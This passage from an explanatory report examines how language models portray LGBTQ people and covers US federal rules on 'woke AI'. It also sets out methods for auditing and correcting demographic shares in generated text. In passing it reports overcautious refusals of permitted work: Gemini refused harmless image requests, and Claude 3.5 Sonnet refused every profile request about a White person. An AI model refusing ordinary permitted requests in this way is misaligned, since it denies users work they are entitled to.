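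None of the studies of profiles and stories described so far did this. Wang and colleagues, Amidei and colleagues, and Shieh and colleagues counted what models wrote. *Unequal Voices* used human readers, but they guessed a speaker's identity, not how common that identity is. The claim that inflated profiles mislead the public is plausible, but these studies do not test it. The claim about researchers needs less evidence, because the error in a simulated survey follows from arithmetic.

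Mistaken beliefs about numbers may also affect attitudes less than people expect. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Hopkins, Sides and Citrin ran seven survey experiments that told some Americans the true size of the immigrant population. The information lowered people's estimates but did little to change their views on immigration. The researchers suggest that wrong estimates may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them. The experiments concerned immigrants, so they are only indirect evidence about gay people, but they give reason to doubt that a few percentage points in either direction would make readers much more or less tolerant.

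### What models write about LGBTQ people

Both positions concern the number of portrayals, but what those portrayals say may matter more to LGBTQ people. *Unequal Voices* examines this in four models with public weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026). The study put each model into everyday conversations and specified who one of the speakers was. Some speakers were described as queer ("a gay man"), some as explicitly not queer ("a straight woman"), and some only as "a man", "a woman" or "a person".

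The conversations covered housing, medicine, work, letters of recommendation and talk between friends. The prompts left the subject open. In one, a friend asks about holiday plans. When playing a man who is not transgender, Gemma described a small gathering with aging parents. When playing a gay man, it generated a complaint about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend." Neither answer is offensive on its own. The researchers wanted to know whether answers like the second one recurred.

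They collected 18,600 texts for each model in each of the five settings, or 372,000 in all, and removed words that named an identity. They then trained a simple classifier on half the texts, based only on which words each text contained, and used it to classify the other half. It identified queer speakers more reliably than the other two groups in every combination of model and setting except medical conversations with Llama and letters of recommendation with Qwen.

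Next, they grouped the texts by topic and compared queer speakers' topics with everyone else's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Wang and colleagues also used for their stereotype score. The topics differed significantly. Queer patients talked disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition, whereas other patients talked about a wider range of complaints. Queer speakers also talked more about pronouns, discrimination and family conflict.

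The comparison with "a straight woman" controls for the effect of mentioning any identity. Such a mention might lead a model to write about identity, because a reader would wonder why the prompt included it. If that were the whole explanation, straight and queer speakers should have differed from unlabeled ones in similar ways, but they also differed from each other in topic. In letters of recommendation, the three groups shared many topics, so models can write about a queer person without making queerness the subject.

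Finally, the researchers showed human readers 204 of the conversations between friends from each of two models, half of them with queer speakers. Three LGBTQ readers rated each text on a five-point scale from "definitely non-queer" to "definitely queer". The researchers assumed that some texts contain no clue, so that readers can only guess, and estimated how many do:

share of "queer" ratings = a × 0.5 + (1 − a) × θ

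Here *a* is the share of texts that contain no clue, and θ is the probability that a reader answers "queer" when there is one. For texts with queer speakers, the estimates were *a* = 0.62 and θ = 0.99 for Gemma, and *a* = 0.26 and θ = 1.00 for Llama. So after the researchers removed the identity terms, 38 percent of Gemma's queer speakers and 74 percent of Llama's were still recognizable.

These percentages depend on the assumption about guessing and on the researchers' generous choice to count the middle of the scale as "queer". By the same formula, the estimates imply that readers chose "queer" about 69 percent of the time for Gemma's queer speakers and 46 percent for the others. The gap is much larger for Llama, at 87 and 29 percent. The readers may also have noticed clues that other people would miss.

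Some difference between the groups would be realistic, because queer people experience more of certain kinds of discrimination. The researchers accept that a model should reflect documented differences in people's lives, but they object to conflict over identity appearing in text about holidays or a sore throat.

### Portrayals of bisexual and nonbinary people

*Unequal Voices* did not include any bisexual speakers, although bisexual women account for much of the excess in profiles. Ostrow and Lopez included bisexual people and found that the models portrayed them and nonbinary people most negatively. They tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small version of Llama 2 in August 2024, using a social psychology theory that describes stereotypes by warmth and competence. People more often harass and neglect groups they see as low in both.

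The researchers first asked 97 people how society views seven groups, including men, women, lesbians and bisexual people, and put similar questions to the models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 ranked the groups in much the same order as the participants did, but rated them more favorably overall. When participants described bisexual people in their own words, their most frequent answer was "confused". Gemini also answered "confused", while GPT-3.5 answered "open-minded" and "misunderstood". The models' answers were more positive partly because of the method, since the models often refused to use negative words and the researchers left such words out of some questions.

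The models then described people and told stories about them. One bisexual character was "condemned" as a threat to a village's morals, and a nonbinary character met with whispers and sideways glances. Words about struggle were common in texts about lesbians, bisexual people and nonbinary people. This part of the study was small, and its reported counts (five prompts, five runs of each and 50 texts per group) are inconsistent. The measurements of warmth and competence were also less clear than in the survey. The examples show that the models write such stories, but they are weak evidence of how often.

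GLAAD cites other evidence of poor portrayals, including a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2 wrote negative content about gay people in about 70 percent of cases, and a *Wired* investigation in which image and video models tended to show LGBTQ people as young and white, with purple hair. GLAAD acknowledges that these findings concern models from 2024 or earlier, but argues that companies disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to tell whether the problems persist.

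Raising the share of LGBTQ characters does nothing to fix this. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 characters and that 74 percent of its queer characters talk about their identity whatever the subject, as in Llama's conversations. If 10 percent of the characters were queer, 74 would fit this pattern and 26 would not. If 90 percent were queer, the numbers would be 666 and 234. Readers would meet nine times as many queer characters with ordinary concerns, but 74 percent of the queer characters would still fit the narrow pattern.

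The inflated profiles may be less narrow than these conversations, because they presented being gay as an unremarkable fact about an engineer or a teacher. This is the best argument for the excess, but a model that makes nearly every woman bisexual and nearly every man gay has replaced one stereotype with another. Nobody has applied the tests in *Unequal Voices* to the profiles, so it is unclear how their content compares.

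### The Gemini images

Google's Gemini app showed in 2024 how a deliberate correction can become a distortion. Three weeks after adding image generation to the app, Google stopped it from producing pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive.

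Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in particular historical settings. The app had also become too cautious. Raghavan wrote that the two faults made it "overcompensate in some cases" and refuse harmless requests in others.

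The episode was mainly about race, and it differs from the excess in profiles in two ways. Google knew which adjustment had gone wrong, whereas the profile study did not identify a cause. Google was also aiming for variety, which the profiles lack. A model that made 10 or 20 percent of people gay or bisexual would show a range, but one that makes 89 percent of women bisexual and none lesbian fails Google's standard of variety, even though the prompt names no historical setting that the answer could contradict.

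Raghavan's distinction between open and specific requests is also useful for sexual orientation. If a user asks for six couples on holiday, the model can reasonably include a same-sex couple without making most of the couples same-sex. If a user asks for a husband and wife, or for a historian's account of a real marriage, the model should write that.

### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump also cites changed historical figures in an executive order that he signed on July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) for distorting AI output and says that DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". One of his examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. He attributes this to training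 that put DEI ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan described an adjustment that Google had applied too broadly.

The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires truthful answers to "prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

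The inflated profiles probably do not break either principle. "Sexual representation" could refer to sexual orientation, but elsewhere the order pairs race with sex, so it may only mean the proportions of women and men. "Manipulation" also suggests intent, and of the possible explanations, favoritism by human raters fits the evidence worst. Someone who requests an invented person is not asking for facts, but a request for a representative sample of American voters is much closer to a factual one, so an inflated share there could plausibly count as a failure of truth-seeking.

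The order's wording isn't limited to one direction of manipulation. A developer who deliberately removed gay characters from a model's stories would also be manipulating representation, although all of the order's examples concern models that went too far in the other direction.

The order applies to what the government buys. It states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market, so a company can sell novelists or advertisers a model with any mix of characters. But developers may prefer to train one model for all their customers, so the rules could affect private customers too.

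In December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), that repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo does not mention representation in outputs or require agencies to count how many invented people are gay. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

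### How agencies apply the order

The order was still in force in fall 2026, but agencies were applying it in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a contract clause that became mandatory on October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Formal rulemaking will follow, so the clause could change again, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the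 law firm Wiley.

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo in which John Tenaglia, a senior purchasing official, told the military services that they must comply with the White House directives. He supplied model contract language that they can adapt to the risks of each purchase.

The administration defends these rules by arguing that the government should not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". That is a reasonable concern for an agency that uses a model to summarize evidence or simulate public opinion. Some critics accept part of this argument. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the government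 should evaluate models for bias. But she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject companies over content they disliked.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of the "unbiased AI principles" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the shorter clause less open to political misuse, though he thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had objected to an earlier draft, with the principles among the disputed points. Hickok (2026) criticized the budget office's memo as too lenient,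 because it let vendors evaluate their own products and subjected existing contracts to too little scrutiny.

GLAAD and the administration both appeal to accuracy, but they disagree about what it requires. In April 2025, after Meta had announced that its AI would present both sides of contentious issues, GLAAD asked Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction". The model listed conversion therapy, a discredited attempt to change a person's orientation, among the approaches that some people explore. GLAAD objected that treating junk science and established facts as two equal sides is misleading, which implies that a neutral answer can still be inaccurate.

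There is less room for such disagreement about the number of gay people in a simulated sample than about characters in fiction, because both sides can check the sample against the same surveys. If an official decided that a gay character whom nobody had requested was "unsolicited ideological content", a vendor would have a reason to train its model to make characters straight unless the user said otherwise. That would not make simulated surveys more accurate, and it would make same-sex couples even rarer in the stories where they are already rare.

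## How can the share be measured well and adjusted?

A sound audit compares a model's texts with a population that matches the people in them, tries several versions of the prompt, and collects enough independent texts. Estimating a share of 9 percent to within 2 percentage points takes about 787 independent texts. The most dependable way to adjust the share is to draw each person's orientation from survey tables outside the model and put it in the prompt. Telling the model what share to aim for usually fails. Experiments have tested these remedies on gender, race, survey answers and abstract choices, so how well they would work for sexual orientation can only be inferred.

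### Setting up the audit

Researchers should first state what the texts are for, because the use determines which share is right. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a study of image generators, makes the target an explicit setting. It tries an even split between demographic groups, a moderately uneven split, and one dominated by a single group, and it logs the proportions and their sources. An even split would be a strange target for sexual orientation, because dividing people equally among heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual would make two-thirds of them sexual minorities.

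If the texts are meant to represent Americans, the next step is to find figures for the right people and year. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses US labor statistics for 2025 and matches each of its 15 occupations to an official category. Some matches are loose. For example, it compares "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations.

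For sexual orientation, age matters most. The prompt should name the country and ask for the person's age, so that researchers can calculate the share to expect. Suppose that 60 percent of a model's people are under 30 and the rest are 30 to 49. With Gallup's figures for those ages, the expected LGBTQ share is:

0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × 10.4% ≈ 18%

That is twice Gallup's figure for all adults.

Researchers should also fix their categories before they see any results. They should record orientation and gender identity separately, and count gay, lesbian and bisexual people separately, since a high total can include no lesbians. They should decide in advance how to classify ambiguous cases, such as "queer" with no further detail or a character referred to as "they".

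The prompt should then come in at least four versions:

- A request for a biography that doesn't mention orientation shows how often the model brings it up.
- An orientation line that accepts any wording shows what the model writes when it must answer but has no list to choose from.
- A list of options in random order shows the effect of having a list, without letting one fixed order influence every answer.
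- The same list with "not stated" added shows how often the model names an orientation only because the form demands one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that future studies leave the options out. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions in the role of different people, and randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the person's description. This reduced the average distance from real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test, changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect on how varied the answers were. An audit should therefore vary the parts of the prompt that carry meaning. An audit of a particular product should also include that product's own prompt, because users don't see an average over many wordings.

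The sampling settings should also match how the model is used. Van der Linden and colleagues kept each model's default temperature because most users and developers do the same. They also published their prompt, scripts and raw profiles, so other researchers can recount the results with different categories.

### How many texts are enough

For independent texts, the number needed for a 95 percent margin of error *m* around a share *p* is:

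n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.09 and m = 0.02, the number of texts needed is 3.8416 × 0.0819 / 0.0004, or about 787. Each version of the prompt needs that many, so the four versions above would need 3,148 in total. Greater precision would add little, since survey estimates for US adults range from 9 to 12 percent.

Groups with a small LGBTQ share need a smaller margin of error. An error of 2 points is too large for people over 65, because Gallup finds that 2.3 percent of them are LGBTQ. Estimating a share that small to within 1 point takes about 864 texts about older people alone.

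These numbers are too low if several texts share a name. A model that makes one "Brandon" gay may tend to make the next one gay too, so the second text adds less information than a text about someone with a new name. The effective sample size is:

effective n = total texts / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here *k* is the number of texts per name and ρ is the within-name correlation. ρ is 0 if texts about the same name are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always agree. If the share is 9 percent and ρ is 0.5, then when Brandon is gay or bisexual in one text, he has a 55 percent chance of being gay or bisexual in the next.

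The profile study by Wang and colleagues had five texts for each of 100 names per sex. The published tables don't give the correlation between texts for the same name. Assuming it was 0.5, the 500 texts for each sex carry as much information as about 167 independent texts (500 / 3). For a share of 9 percent, the Wilson interval would then run from 5.5 to 14.3 percent instead of 6.8 to 11.8 percent.

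More texts about the same names would hardly help. With 100 names and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size can never exceed 200, even with a thousand texts per name. Researchers who want to generalize to other names should use many names and generate one text for each. If they keep five texts per name, they need about 473 names to match 787 independent texts. The same applies to prompt wordings, because a thousand answers to one wording are weak evidence of how the model responds to others.

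The correlation is also a finding in itself. A total of 9 percent could mean that every name has a 9 percent chance of belonging to a gay or bisexual person, or that 9 names in 100 always do and the rest never do. The model would produce different kinds of people when a user repeats a request only in the first case.

### Counting refusals and silences

Suppose researchers send a model 1,000 requests. The model refuses 50, writes 150 texts that state no orientation, and describes 720 people as heterosexual and 80 as sexual minorities. The minority share is then 8 percent of requests, 8.4 percent of texts and 10 percent of stated orientations. A report should give all four counts so readers can calculate whichever share they need.

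Researchers may try to estimate the orientation of a survey respondent who skips the question, but an invented person has only the traits in the text, so there is nothing to estimate if the text doesn't give an orientation. Adding a "not stated" option could raise the minority share of stated orientations if the model used it mostly for people it would otherwise have called heterosexual.

Researchers need to count refusals separately for each group. Van der Linden and colleagues discarded malformed responses and asked again, which could hardly affect their results because under 1 percent of responses were malformed. In the profile study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request about a White person, and discarding refusals in the same way would have hidden this important result.

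### Leaving orientation out

The simplest remedy is not to ask the model for a sexual orientation. A designer who wants six typical users of a banking app probably doesn't need to know it. The large excess appeared when prompts required the model to state an orientation, so dropping that requirement removes the most direct source of the problem without any drawback.

Leaving orientation out of the prompt doesn't remove every trace of it from the text. A biography may mention a wife, and a love story needs a couple. If a model makes nearly all its couples a man and a woman, omitting orientation from the prompt won't change that. A team whose customer personas never include a gay person may also assume it has no gay customers.

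### Drawing people from survey tables

When orientation does matter, a short program can choose it before the model writes anything. The table below shows a plan for 1,000 American adults. The numbers of people are rounded and illustrative. The LGBTQ rates come from Gallup, with one rate for both sexes in the older groups.

| Group | People | LGBTQ rate | Expected LGBTQ people |
|---|---|---|---|
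| Generation Z women | 80 | 31% | 24.8 |
| Generation Z men | 80 | 12% | 9.6 |
| Millennial women | 140 | 18% | 25.2 |
| Millennial men | 140 | 9% | 12.6 |
| Generation X women | 125 | 4.8% | 6.0 |
| Generation X men | 125 | 4.8% | 6.0 |
| Older women | 165 | 2% | 3.3 |
| Older men | 145 | 2% | 2.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9.0% | 90.4 |

For each person, the program works as follows:

1. It takes the next person's age group and sex from the table, for example a Generation Z woman.
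2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.31, she is LGBTQ.
3. If she is, a second draw selects a specific identity, such as bisexual or lesbian, from the survey's figures for her group.
4. It puts the result in the prompt, for example "a 24-year-old bisexual woman".

The total will vary by chance, usually between about 73 and 107 LGBTQ people. A researcher who wants a fixed number can round the last column instead, which gives 91.

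The combinations of traits matter as much as the total. If the program gave everyone the same 9 percent chance, it would still produce about 90 LGBTQ people, but about 28 of them would be in the two oldest groups, instead of 6, and only 7 would be Generation Z women, instead of 25. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that tables listing each trait separately can lead to unrealistic combinations, such as a person who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance.

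Li and colleagues also tested how much of a persona a model should write. They drew age, sex, race and state from joint census tables, then had models add progressively more detail, from income and occupation to politics, hobbies and free-form descriptions. Six models wrote about a million personas. When Llama 3.1 70B simulated the 2024 US presidential election, the personas with only census traits came closest to the real result. With the most model-written detail, the Democratic candidate won every state. Instructions to be neutral made no substantial difference. So a researcher who takes sexual orientation from a survey but lets the model choose politics and occupation may still get a very unrealistic population.

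Simulating a realistic population doesn't guarantee realistic answers either. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the traits of actual survey respondents and asked it to answer as each of them. The distance between its answers and the real results was 0.48, no better than the 0.46 they got with less closely matched simulated people. The model gave too narrow a range of answers in both cases.

The model's portrayal of each person can also remain stereotyped. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people, some writing as themselves and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. When a model played a non-binary person describing life in America, its answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to non-binary people's own answers in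 16 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, it answered a question about immigration by writing about not being able to see the border.

Using a typical name instead of a label, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man", made the answers somewhat more like those of real group members. Few names suggest that someone is gay, so this method doesn't carry over to sexual orientation. A researcher could instead mention a detail such as a man's husband, or tell the model to bring up orientation only where it is relevant. These studies tested neither idea.

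### Stating the target in the prompt

Telling the model that 9 percent of the people it describes should be LGBTQ probably won't produce that share, because each request produces only one person, and models trained as assistants tend to give the same answer almost every time.

Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that stated a distribution and asked for one answer at a time. Some included examples, feedback on earlier mistakes or step-by-step reasoning. The best still had an average error of 0.43, compared with 0.52 for the plain version. Raising the temperature can't fix this either. For some tasks, the model gave one answer such a high probability that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

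Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, found the same problem with gender, race and the tone of texts about 39 occupations. Stating the target made the average error larger in all four of their models, though it helped in some cases. A user who relies on this method should therefore check the output.

Asking the model to describe the whole distribution in one reply works much better. On the opinion questions, it cut the distance from real surveys to 0.22, which means that 22 percent of the answers would still have to change to match the survey. A program can then draw people from the model's description, but actual survey figures are better when they exist.

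### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to give several responses at once and state a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary requests. A user who asks for five love stories this way might therefore see a same-sex couple that would almost never appear in five separate requests.

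More varied output can still have the wrong shares. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, the resulting distribution was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. An ordinary request kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. The method appears to recover the proportions of the training text, which may be the source of the excess. In the earlier made-up example, recovering those proportions perfectly would still make three-quarters of people gay or bisexual.

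Asking for probabilities may not be necessary for variety either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to list all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the valid ones after the plain request and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92 percent after the plain request and 94 percent with probabilities.

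### Training towards a target

A developer can also change the model itself. Jiang and colleagues added a marker to the vocabulary for each possible answer, such as male or female. They trained the model until the markers' probabilities matched the target, and trained it to write text that fits each marker. To produce a text, the program draws a marker at random using the model's probabilities instead of a table, and the model continues from there.

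For Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, the average error over six sets of targets fell from 0.267 to 0.085. The table shows its results for one of these sets, the real shares of men and women in US occupations, with the error given as the average gap in percentage points. In the short-answer task, the prompt asked for the gender directly. In the story task, the model wrote about a day in a worker's life.

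| Method | Error, short answers | Error, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 13.0 | 26 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 23.1 | 26 |
| Instruction to follow real-world statistics | 19.5 | 43 |
| Ordinary training on examples in the right proportions | 24.7 | 25 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 17.7 | 26 |
| Training with markers | 8.6 | 26 |

Training with markers worked well for short answers but did not change the gender balance in stories. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations are harder to override in long texts. If the same is true of sexual orientation, this training might correct the excess of LGBTQ people in profiles but not the shortage of same-sex couples in stories.

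Training on preferred and rejected answers, a standard form of preference training, was especially bad at producing an even split. When the target was half men and half women, the model chose the same gender every time for a given occupation. This kind of training can teach a model to settle on one gender even if the preferred answers come from a balanced set.

Ordinary training can work better with enough data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on real answers from three large social surveys. They measured variety by collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. Before training, three of the models had typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey respondents. After training with enough data, all four came close to the respondents' level.

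A correct collision probability doesn't prove that the shares are right. For a population with 9 percent sexual minorities, it is:

0.09² + 0.91² ≈ 0.84

A model that made 91 percent of people sexual minorities would have the same collision probability as one that made 9 percent of them sexual minorities. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model whose predicted answers closely match the real distribution must also have about the right collision probability, but the reverse isn't true. An audit of sexual orientation therefore has to report the share of each group.

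A model can produce the right share of each trait but still combine the traits in unrealistic ways. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a model answer like a particular group, such as Germans or conservatives. One was to describe the group briefly in the prompt, and the other was to train versions of the model on Reddit posts by the group's members. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, the trained versions came closer to the real answers when each question was taken separately. The prompted model was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither method did this well.

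A similar failure for sexual orientation would be a model that makes 9 percent of people LGBTQ at every age. To avoid this, a developer would need a separate target for each combination of age and sex, like the eight rows in the table of 1,000 people. The method of Jiang and colleagues already allows a different target for each occupation, so it could probably allow one for each of these groups too. But it requires access to the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't release for Claude and OpenAI doesn't release for its main GPT models. Customers of these companies can still draw people from a survey table.
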